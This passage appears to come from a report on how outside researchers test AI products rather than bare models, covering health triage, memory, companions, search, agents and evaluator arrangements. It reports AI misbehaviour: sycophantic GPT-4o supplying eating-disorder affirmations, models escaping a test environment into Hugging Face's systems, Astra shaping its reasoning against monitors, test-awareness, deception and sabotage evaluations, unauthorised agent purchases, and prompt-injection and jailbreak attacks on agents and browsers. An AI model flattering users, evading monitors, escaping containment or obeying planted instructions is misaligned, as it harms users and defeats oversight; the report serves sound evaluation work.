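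The replication also allows a rough comparison between app and API. ChatGPT Health gave an acceptable answer to 80.0% of the 60 basic descriptions, and the six API models averaged 81.8%. On the four emergencies, ChatGPT Health missed one and the API models missed 8 of 48. Although it is sold for health, the product did about as well on this exercise as general models, some of which were newer than the model it ran on.

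Instructions like those a company might hide in a system prompt also affected scores. Fraile Navarro and colleagues added instructions to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious an illness is from how soon it needs attention. GPT-5.3 Instant then scored 90.0%, the highest in the paper, though on a single run. An API test of the bare model could therefore overstate or understate the score of a health app with its own instructions by several points.

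The criticism considerably weakens the 52% figure. It does not affect the banner results, because those recorded only whether the banner appeared and did not depend on choosing a letter or judging the tone of a reply.

### A product that has moved on

Mount Sinai tested a version of ChatGPT Health that ran on GPT-5 mini with reasoning. By the July launch, free users had GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users had GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 70% of early users' health conversations took place outside the dedicated health area, so ChatGPT can now use connected records in any conversation if the user permits it. A test confined to the health area would miss many health conversations.

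OpenAI reports better results from its own tests. For *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), doctors compared replies from several models with answers written by other doctors who had unlimited time and internet access. Across 3,500 responses, they rated GPT-5.5 Instant highest and found it missed fewer warning signs. OpenAI's automated monitors also flagged factual problems in 71% fewer health responses than two months earlier. These would be substantial improvements if confirmed, but neither announcement includes a triage error rate or mentions the crisis banner.

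*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* provides some outside evidence on newer models, using questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 gave insufficiently urgent advice in 7 of 150 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 14 and Grok 4.1 in 20. Among the 50 high-risk questions, the counts were 4, 8 and 11. The fall for ChatGPT from 52% in Mount Sinai's test to 8% here (4 of 50) does not measure progress, because the cases and the scale differ. The paper also covers general-purpose models, and provides little evidence on how Health uses a person's records.

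The most useful missing test is one that scores chatbots on a whole conversation. In the Australian replication, 60% of the free-text replies made the advice conditional on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% asked a direct question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose scripting the patient's answers in advance, so that every chatbot can ask for the information it needs before the tester scores its final advice. Running all 960 of Mount Sinai's prompts as five-turn conversations would take 4,800 messages, or four days of continuous automated testing at the Stanford team's pace.

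Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) lists children's care, the safety of medicines and languages other than English as subjects for further work. Connected records also belong on that list, because they are the main difference between Health and an ordinary chat.

### What a fresh account leaves out

Mount Sinai started a new chat for every prompt so that one answer could not influence the next. This is good experimental practice, but few regular users have an empty account. Of the ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues examined, 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. A fresh account has no such memories, so a tester who uses one cannot measure any effect they have on the answers.

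For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the US to test how the chatbots respond in real accounts. Participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted in 13 set questions and copied the replies into a survey. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash through APIs, with no history.

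On all nine questions that asked for recommendations, such as films, restaurants or companies, real users' accounts gave more varied answers than the API. Asked to name five companies, the models recommended Tesla 93% of the time through the API and 35% of the time in users' accounts. For Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, the figures were 91% and 37%. On one medical exam question, users' accounts between them gave all four possible answers, including some that never appeared through the API.

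The study's design does not show that memory caused all of this, because real accounts also differ from a bare API call in all the other product layers. The researchers also deliberately chose exam questions that the models already answered inconsistently. In a cleaner experiment, each volunteer would ask the same question twice in their own account, once with memory on and once with it off.

The researchers did isolate the effect of history in a simulation. They gave the API models either old conversations from a public collection or a short description of an invented user, then asked 514 general-knowledge questions for each of ten simulated users. Gemini's scores with this context were consistently lower than any of its scores without it. The spread between simulated users was comparable to the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. Personal context unrelated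 to the question can evidently reduce accuracy.

A user's chat history can also make a model more agreeable. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) gave 38 US college students a chatbot to use for two weeks in place of their usual one. Each student sent it 90 messages on average. The researchers then took personal quarrels from the Reddit forum behind the AITA test and asked several models for advice on them, with and without a student's history. They measured how often the model failed to say that the person had done anything wrong.

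A short memory profile of the user had the largest effect in three of the five models, increasing this kind of agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable with the full conversations but did not change significantly with the profile. GPT-5.1 did not change significantly with either, so the problem isn't inevitable. Some of the increase did not depend on information about the user, because invented conversations also made Llama 15% and Gemini 9% more agreeable.

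The students also rated explanations of political topics. These explanations reflected a student's views more closely only when the model had correctly inferred those views. GPT-4.1 Mini got them at least roughly right for 71% of students, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%.

Jain and colleagues built their own chatbot on an API, so this was a replica audit, and its memory profiles were not the ones ChatGPT or Gemini would have written. The result still suggests that people who leave memory on may get more flattery, at least from some models, than the Stanford team recorded with memory off.

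### The flattering update of April 2025

The clearest case of sycophancy in a product came to light without a formal test. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. People soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger, which ChatGPT supplied.

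OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it acknowledged that the model had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The company explained, in a passage quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its developer forum, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, such as thumbs-up ratings, and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

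OpenAI did not catch the sycophancy in its tests before release. Its testers had focused on tone and style and had not been explicitly told to look for sycophancy. The eating-disorder example took a single message, so an outsider with a new account and the right twenty questions could probably have found the problem on the first day. But OpenAI began withdrawing the update after only three days, and an academic study takes longer than that to design.

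In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to change its training and system prompts, let more users test updates before release and widen its evaluations. The withdrawal removed the worst version, but Kirgis and colleagues still recorded sycophancy from GPT-4o in ChatGPT that autumn, in their conversations about delusions.

### Companions and teenagers

Companion apps offer a character who acts as a friend or partner. Testing their protections for minors requires an account, because a user's stated age and parental settings have no equivalent in an ordinary API call. Campaign groups and journalists have done most of this testing, with adults posing as teenagers.

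ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, two US campaign groups, spent 50 hours in 2025 talking to characters on Character.AI through accounts registered to children. They counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every five minutes. The groups chose the characters and defined harm themselves, so the count is better evidence of what a child could encounter than of what a typical child does. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s that November. Testers now need to check whether the company can tell which users are under 18.

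Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, used teenage test accounts on Meta AI in 2025 and found that the assistant would discuss plans for suicide and disordered eating. Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026 but kept the assistant available to them. That month, Common Sense Media criticised Grok because its companions engaged in erotic role-play and its app was poor at recognising teenagers.

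In October 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, got round ChatGPT's parental controls in about five minutes by logging out and creating a new account, a weakness that no test of the underlying model would have revealed.

These investigations show that particular protections failed on particular days, but they don't provide failure rates to compare between companies or track over time. To measure those rates, testers would need to run the same scripted conversations on every app every few months, and use matching adult accounts to show what the teenage settings change.

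### Answers in search

Google's AI Overviews, which had more than two billion monthly users by mid-2025, reach people who never chose to use a chatbot. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested them with 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care, most taken directly from real searches. An automated browser, not logged in to Google, submitted the questions from a New York address over two days in April 2025.

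An AI Overview appeared for 84% of the questions. In 322 cases the page also had a featured snippet, an older kind of answer box that quotes one website. People who compared the two answers found them inconsistent in about a third of cases, but fewer than 2% of the pairs flatly contradicted each other, for example on whether something is safe. Most of the other inconsistent pairs gave different numbers or conditions, such as how long baby acne lasts. The comparison does not show which answer was wrong.

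Only 11% of the overviews advised consulting a health professional, compared with 7% of the snippets. Hu and colleagues treat this as a serious gap, but acknowledge that nobody has established which questions need such advice. A question about when babies start to smile probably doesn't. Explicit advice to consult a professional was more common, at 13% to 21%, for the yes-or-no questions that the team reworded to ask whether something was safe or unsafe.

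Reassuringly, the overviews did not simply follow the wording of the question. Parents who asked whether juice was "unsafe" for infants were no more likely to get a negative answer than those who asked whether it was "safe".

The browser also recorded 157 cases in which the page's code contained an AI Overview that Google had hidden from users. Many of the hidden answers contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material, and 16% were irrelevant, compared with about 1% of visible answers. Google was evidently generating poor answers and filtering out some of them before display. Testing the model alone would have made the product look worse than it was, whereas in the health study it would have missed a fault.

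In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assess more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Poor sourcing was the most common fault, with serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers, and 20% had major errors of accuracy. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.

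Journalists are well qualified to spot errors in news, but broadcasters have a stake in how AI companies credit their work, and that criterion had the most failures. The 20% for accuracy is therefore the safer figure to quote. Both studies date from the first half of 2025, and Google and the others have changed their models several times since. Hu and colleagues searched without an account, so their results don't reflect any use Google makes of a signed-in person's history.

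### Images, video and speech

Testers of generated media often check whether a product will make something it shouldn't. In October 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, gave OpenAI's Sora 2 twenty false claims and got convincing videos for 16 of them. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 58% to 92%. The test showed that the safeguards were easy to get past, but it was too small to detect a modest improvement after an update.

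There is much more evidence about Grok because it posted its images publicly on X. Around the new year of 2026, users had it undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok had posted in 11 days. It estimated that about three million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The second estimate is less precise because it rests on only about 100 images in the sample. The New York Times, using a different method, estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

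X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers, then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Counting public posts was a strong method because it needed no test prompts and measured what people actually made. But it can't measure images that users generate privately in the Grok app.

Live speech is harder to test than any of these, because testers have to produce speech, interrupt at the right moment and grade tone as well as words. Speak's comparison covered only interruptions in language lessons, so a test for the general public would also need callers who are upset, confused or very young.

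| Feature | Outside tests found | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Health advice | Ramaswamy and colleagues in ChatGPT Health; Fraile Navarro and colleagues with the same cases through APIs | Full conversations, and answers that use connected medical records |
| Memory | Wang, Ho and Koyejo with 800 users' accounts; Dash and colleagues with donated records; Jain and colleagues with a replica | The same accounts with memory on and off |
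| Flattery after an update | Users' complaints about GPT-4o in April 2025 | Routine tests that run on the day of an update |
| Companions and minors | Campaign groups on Character.AI; Common Sense Media on Meta AI and Grok; Fowler on ChatGPT's parental controls | Failure rates comparable between apps and over time |
| Search | Hu and colleagues on AI Overviews; the European Broadcasting Union and BBC on news | Signed-in users and current versions |
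| Images and video | NewsGuard on Sora 2; the Center for Countering Digital Hate and The New York Times on Grok | Privately generated material, and repeat tests after fixes |
| Live speech | Speak's comparison of interruptions | Callers in distress, and the effect of tone |

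## What is known about agents that act in users' accounts?

Testing an agent takes more work than grading a chat reply, because an agent also changes things outside the chat, for example by sending an email or placing an order. A tester has to check what happened in the user's accounts as well as what the agent reported. OpenAI's dots, available to Plus subscribers since 2 December, are an example of such agents.

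### What a dot does

Each dot has its own cloud computer, and at launch dots ran on GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI, a dot's owner gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs and decides what it may do on its own. The dot keeps working after the owner has closed ChatGPT. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) gives the example of a dot that watches an internet bill, reports a price rise and looks for a better deal.

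In a longer job that OpenAI describes, a dot finds that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves. Ortiz reports that dots can also sign in to websites using ChatGPT's own password manager or 1Password. OpenAI plans to give dots email addresses.

OpenAI already had an agent for long tasks, ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business catatan rilis* (2026), a release log, records its launch on 9 July. Work uses connected apps and files, can run on a schedule or watch for changes, and lets the user approve important actions. In August OpenAI extended it to websites where the user is signed in, so it can now access much of what a dot can. Unlike Work, a dot also looks for ways to help before its owner asks.

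That initiative makes dots harder to test. A chat test starts with a question, but a dot may act without being asked, so the tester also has to check for actions the dot should not have taken. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes the agents as "built to handle everything", which leaves evaluators without a natural list of tasks to cover.

### Testing the television refund

To test the refund job, a researcher would need an email account containing a receipt, a dot with permission to read the account, and a shop whose price falls during the test. If the dot missed the price drop, the model might have overlooked it, the email connection might have failed, or the shop might have blocked automated visitors. A researcher who repeated the test a month later would find different prices and perhaps a different policy.

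The result would also depend on permissions. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that settings determine when ChatGPT can read from a connected account or act in it, and that these settings do not override an employer's policies. Whether it is a fault for a dot to send an email without asking therefore depends on the setting. If each of five apps could be disconnected, read-only or open to action, there would be 243 combinations to test for each task.

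Rare faults take a long time to find when each task is long. To show with 95% confidence that a fault occurs in fewer than 1% of runs, a tester needs about 300 runs without that fault. If each run took three days, doing them one after another would take almost two and a half years. Splitting them across thirty accounts would cut that to a month and cost about $600 in Plus subscriptions, but the tester would have to fill all thirty accounts with believable emails, appointments and purchases.

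The product might change during a month-long test. Forlini reports that in November OpenAI began sending dots' tasks to different models, starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, and then released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. A test that began in late October would therefore have mixed results from several configurations, and the tester could not have separated them afterwards without a version identifier for each step.

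A test can also affect people who never agreed to take part. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot rearranges shifts for a volunteer event. Mistakes during a test of this task could send real volunteers to the wrong place, and a test of apartment searches might waste a landlord's time.

Researchers can avoid this by using consenting recipients and invented shops, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, as Apollo Research's work on Muse Spark suggested. Mock websites also lack many of the complications of real ones, such as expired logins and sudden pop-ups. A sensible study would do most of its runs on mock sites, then repeat a few on real ones under supervision, using reversible actions.

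OpenAI introduced its own test, LifeVal, in November. It covers everyday jobs such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. These are good choices, but an agent can finish a job and still do it badly. For example, a dot could clear its owner's inbox by unsubscribing them from every list, including the one from their child's school. An outside version of the test should count unwanted actions separately from unfinished tasks.

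### The safeguards around a dot

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes protections in the model and the product. KBY Technologies' *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots* summarises further controls that OpenAI announced in December.

| Safeguard | Purpose | What an outside test would need |
|---|---|---|
| Protected workspace | Gives each dot its own computer | Permission to try to break out of it |
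| Custom Rules | Let the owner set preferences for the dot's actions | Matching accounts with different rules |
| Separate check | Reviews the dot's actions before it takes them | A record of what the check stopped |
| Approvals | Require the owner's consent to every purchase, and allow the owner to review emails before the dot sends them | Real users who receive many requests |
| Wallet | Keeps card details from the dot and the seller | Test cards and a cooperating shop |
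| Activity view | Lists current tasks and what the dot is monitoring | Independent logs from the connected accounts |

The separate check is especially important because it can work while the owner is asleep, but it is also one of the hardest parts to test from outside. If a dot doesn't send a harmful email, an outside evaluator can't tell whether the model never tried or the check stopped it. The owner is safe either way, but the difference matters because if the model regularly tries to send such emails, one failure in the check could release many of them.

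Google describes a similar design for its Chrome agent in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025). A second model reviews each planned action without seeing the web page, which Google says prevents the page from misleading both models in the same way. A test of dots should establish whether their check has the same protection.

Approvals have a different weakness. Someone who approves twenty harmless requests a day may stop reading them and then approve a harmful one. Measuring this would take a study of real account owners over several weeks, because API tests and automated test accounts can't reproduce human fatigue.

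### Has anyone outside OpenAI tested dots?

OpenAI's release notes mention one piece of outside testing. OpenAI says it used its own models and third-party security firms to do "extensive penetration testing" of its arrangement with Linq, the messaging company that carries texts between dots and their owners. The notes don't name the firms or include results. Penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission, can show whether a stranger could take over the text channel, but not whether the dot makes good decisions.

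No independent group appears to have published a test of the complete product by early December. In November, OpenAI began embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their subjects as model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems.

Dots still have no public API, but two recent additions to OpenAI's API would make a replica audit easier. On the day dots launched, OpenAI (2026) added computer use to its Agents API, which lets developers' agents work in a browser that OpenAI hosts. OpenAI's *Catatan rilis* (2026) shows that GPT-6.1 Terra, one of the models behind dots, became available in the API on 26 October.

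A replica built with the Agents API would be a reasonable way to study how well the models navigate websites, but a poor test of OpenAI's safeguards, because the developer's own application manages sign-ins and approves access to websites. If the replica visited a site it should have avoided, the researcher's approval system might be at fault. If it avoided such sites, that would not show that OpenAI's system works.

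### ChatGPT agent had outside tests

More is known about ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025 and has since withdrawn. It combined deep research with Operator, an earlier tool that carried out tasks in a remote browser. It could also run code and read connected services such as Google Drive.

The *ChatGPT agent System Card* reports that OpenAI treated the agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability. Under OpenAI's rules, that level means a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do so, but activated the safeguards for that level as a precaution. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks* reports that the product also required a "Watch Mode" for monitoring when sending emails and blocked bank transfers by default.

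The Decoder also reports that outside biosecurity experts, safety institutes and researchers reviewed the protections. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how the UK government's AI Security Institute used internal material to test the safeguards against biological misuse. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released product.

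CAISI found two new security flaws in OpenAI's agent that, under some circumstances, could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI's protections should have made the flaws useless, but CAISI got past them by combining ordinary software flaws with a way of hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

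This is the best available evidence that testing a complete agent is worthwhile. Testing the model alone would have missed the software flaws, and conventional security reviewers might have dismissed them as harmless. It also suggests that companies can arrange such access when they want to. But CAISI was looking for security flaws, and its findings do not show how often the agent booked the wrong flight or misread an email when nobody was attacking it.

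OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now sends users to ChatGPT Work and its cloud browser instead. These successors may share some of the old agent's software and safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell how much, so they cannot assume that the 2025 results still apply.

### Instructions hidden in web pages

CAISI's attack relied partly on prompt injection, to which every agent that reads text written by strangers is vulnerable. Someone plants instructions in a web page, email or document, and the AI system follows them as if they came from the user. This might make a chatbot without tools give a strange answer, but it could make an agent with access to an inbox forward private messages. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) calls the problem "a frontier security challenge".

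AI browsers are particularly exposed because they read web pages while the user is signed in to other sites. In August 2025 Chaikin and Sahib, who work for the browser company Brave, reported in *Agentic Browser Security* that Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, did not properly separate the user's request from the text of a page. As a result, instructions on a page could make Comet act in the user's other accounts. Perplexity issued fixes, but Brave later tested them and found them incomplete. Brave competes with Perplexity and had a reason to publicise the fault, but Perplexity's attempts to fix it suggest that it was real.

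OpenAI's products have had similar problems. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* discusses an attack on ChatGPT that outside security researchers reported in 2025. In testing, it worked 50% of the time when the user asked for research on their own emails. That figure applies only to this attack and this request, but the request was ordinary and the user did not have to make a mistake.

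OpenAI argues in the same article that filters usually miss well-developed attacks. A filter has to recognise a lie, often without knowing what the user wanted or what is normal for them. This is a good reason to limit the damage a deceived agent can do. For example, OpenAI checks a web address against an independent list of public pages before an agent opens it automatically. An address on the list is less likely to contain the user's private information, which an attacker could collect if the agent opened the link.

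When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its security chief compared prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s and argued that people would need to learn to use agents responsibly. Willison doubted that the average person ever learned to avoid viruses, and thought phones had reduced the problem by restricting what software could do. He credited OpenAI with serious effort but remained sceptical of browser agents in general.

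Anthropic tested its own browser agent on 123 cases covering 29 kinds of attack and published the results in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025). The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new protections and 11.2% with them. Even the lower rate was too high to let that version use a bank account unsupervised. Companies have released stronger models since, so these rates are probably out of date, but the comparison still shows that measures around a model can halve the success rate of attacks.

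### What a model-level test leaves out

Researchers can test for this weakness through an API by giving a model a web page with planted instructions and recording whether it follows them. This is a good way to compare models because every model can get the same page. But the test leaves out the checks that might stop the harmful action, so it can make an agent look more dangerous than it is.

The same test can also make an agent look safer than it is. In the real product, the agent may have saved passwords, years of email and permission to act overnight. It also reads far more pages than the test contains. If attacks are independent, an agent that obeys one in 100 has about an even chance of obeying at least one of the first 69. A separate check that stopped nine out of ten of these failures would raise that number of attacks to about 690.

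That improvement would be much smaller if the attacks that deceived the agent also got past the check. Testing the two separately would not reveal this, so outsiders would have to attack the complete product, preferably with logs of what the model attempted and what each safeguard stopped. They would also need the company's permission, since planting such attacks could look like a crime.

### Few companies publish tests of their agents

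*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest picture of what companies disclose about their agents. The researchers collected public information about 30 agents, including chat assistants, AI browsers and business tools, and asked the developers for corrections. They found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23.

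The index also identifies the 13 agents with the greatest autonomy. Companies had published safety evaluations of the agent's own behaviour for only four of them, including ChatGPT agent. Some of the other companies may have tested their agents and kept the results private, but a customer who wanted to compare the agents' safety before connecting an email account would have had almost no published evidence to use.

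These figures cover the market at the end of 2025, before dots and Meta's Muse agent existed. The newer agents have reached far more people's accounts. Forlini names a start-up, Instinct, as another competitor. Counting how many of today's agents have been tested by outsiders would be a useful update and would take little work.

Regulators may learn more than the public does. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reports in its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that Meta has committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. The scheme lets the ICO examine the technology, the user experience and feedback as Muse develops. KBY Technologies reports that OpenAI agreed to a similar scheme for dots, which the ICO announced on 2 December.

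The schemes could reveal problems that a short test would miss, because the ICO can follow the products over time. But they concern personal data, so they may not cover an agent that buys the wrong thing while handling the data lawfully. KBY Technologies found that neither the ICO nor OpenAI had published a reporting schedule or a list of what counts as a problem. It cites a report by the trade site PPC Land that the ICO refused a freedom of information request for its correspondence with Meta about Muse. If the ICO also withholds the monitoring reports, outside researchers will not be able to use them.

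## Do companies' arrangements with outside evaluators cover their apps?

Companies' arrangements with outside evaluators are voluntary, and nearly all of them cover the model rather than the app. Several AI companies invite outside groups of their choice to test their models before release, and in autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let some of these groups work inside the company.

### Tests before release

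OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints (versions of a model saved during development) since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged tests of long autonomous tasks, scheming, evading oversight, planning laboratory work, and hacking. It summarises such tests in a system card, the safety document it publishes with a model. Government institutes in the US and UK take part under voluntary agreements, and OpenAI says it was among the first companies to sign one.

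The version that outsiders test before release may not be the one that customers get. In April 2026, OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards and that, in its own tests, the final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards). But the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test that configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

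METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, has tried assessing whole companies instead of single releases. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and explained how it used and monitored AI. The companies also approved which non-public information METR could disclose. These assessments can reveal risks in models that no customer has yet used, but they have little to do with consumer apps.

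### The outside tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a useful example because Astra powered dots at launch and can answer harder questions in ChatGPT Voice. The card has eight outside evaluations with their own headings, counting from its opening to its section on security controls. That count excludes the appendices OpenAI added later in September, one of which covers dots.

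The evaluators include SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and two security companies, Gray Swan and Irregular. Irregular also published its results separately in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Evaluator | Subject | What it tested | One result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Attacks on outside targets during simulated hacking exercises | Model | Such attacks in 60 of 499 runs, but 2 of 500 when the rules more clearly barred internet use |
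| UK AI Security Institute | How easily others could monitor its reasoning | Model | Astra could control the form of its written reasoning in 93% of samples, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48% |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Near-final model | False data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task |
| SecureBio | Biological knowledge and tasks | Model | The highest score SecureBio had seen on its virology test |
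| Irregular | Hacking ability | Model | 86 of 226 challenges solved on one test, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Gray Swan | Prompt injection | Model with safeguards | Estimated attack success of 8.5% over 15 attempts, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| SecureBio | Refusal of dangerous biology requests | Model with safeguards | Refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused |
| Four private firms | Jailbreaks | Model with safeguards | None found that met OpenAI's criteria |

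Five of the eight tested a model alone and three tested a model with safeguards. None tested a shipped consumer feature.

Some of the tests were also short. Apollo had three days to test Astra, and the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting. Apollo therefore did not treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment. The UK institute could not complete its tests of how well others can monitor Astra when it works as an agent.

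OpenAI itself tested the subjects closest to everyday use. It simulated long conversations with troubled users and found that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. It also tested six kinds of risk to under-18s, with its protections for them in place. Outsiders would struggle to repeat that test because OpenAI derived the examples from real use. HealthBench is public, so outsiders can run it through the API. This is useful because OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores on 22 September after finding a misconfiguration in its earlier run.

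The card also gives good evidence that testing a bare model can be a misleading guide to the product. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces, with and without instructions on when to ask for the user's approval. Users get these instructions by default. Without them, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of tests, compared with 3.4% for Astra. With them, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Testing only the bare models would therefore suggest that Astra reduced such errors by a factor of 5.5, when users could expect a factor of about 2.7.

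Safeguards also vary between interfaces. OpenAI's new monitor, which looks for signs that Astra is exceeding its instructions, covers ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and OpenAI's Responses API. It does not cover OpenAI's Chat Completions API, so a tester who used that API would be examining Astra without a safeguard that ChatGPT users have.

However, app access isn't always better for testers. The four private firms used a special testing API that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. OpenAI says, plausibly, that this let them look for weaknesses far more systematically than ordinary product access would have. Because the API gave outsiders access to a model with its safeguards attached, OpenAI has already built part of what a research endpoint would need, though adding ChatGPT's memory, search and age settings would take more work.

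### Four groups inside OpenAI

The move towards embedded assessments followed a serious failure in 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

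Anthropic pledged to let evaluators work inside the company, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI, including desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. But in its announcement ten days later, OpenAI named no partners and said only that evaluators might come to its offices for the most sensitive work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

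OpenAI published its priorities and principles for assessors the same day. They depend on two terms, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that evidence can test, and a safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing a risk adequately. OpenAI wants outsiders to check its safety cases and test its safeguards. It also wants authorised tests of how agents interact with access controls under realistic conditions, and a test of dots could qualify.

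The first phase, which OpenAI announced on 16 November, does not include one. The table draws on OpenAI's descriptions, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and on announcements by two of the assessors: Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Arrangement |
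|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the inner workings of models | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward), and probably its monitoring later | METR sets its own priorities within agreed limits |
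| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (cheating to get a good score) | Six weeks from early December; a public report |

OpenAI says these assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", which almost by definition excludes ChatGPT. Transluce's work on manipulation comes closest to consumers' concerns, since a manipulative model could harm app users. Transluce studies child safety in other work, but in this pilot it is checking OpenAI's tests of models, so it won't find out how ChatGPT treats teenagers who use it every night.

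### Publication, disputes and conflicts of interest

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing those results. If the restrictions affect its conclusions, Transluce can say so publicly.

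Apollo has similar terms. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Transluce first takes disagreements with OpenAI to a contact at the company. It can then take them to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. No outside body decides a dispute, because the committee, which OpenAI describes as independent, is part of OpenAI's own governance.

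OpenAI's protocols also call for assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and observe cooling-off periods. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work, which seems fair because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, but work that helps them find faults in training can still be valuable.

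### The argument over terms

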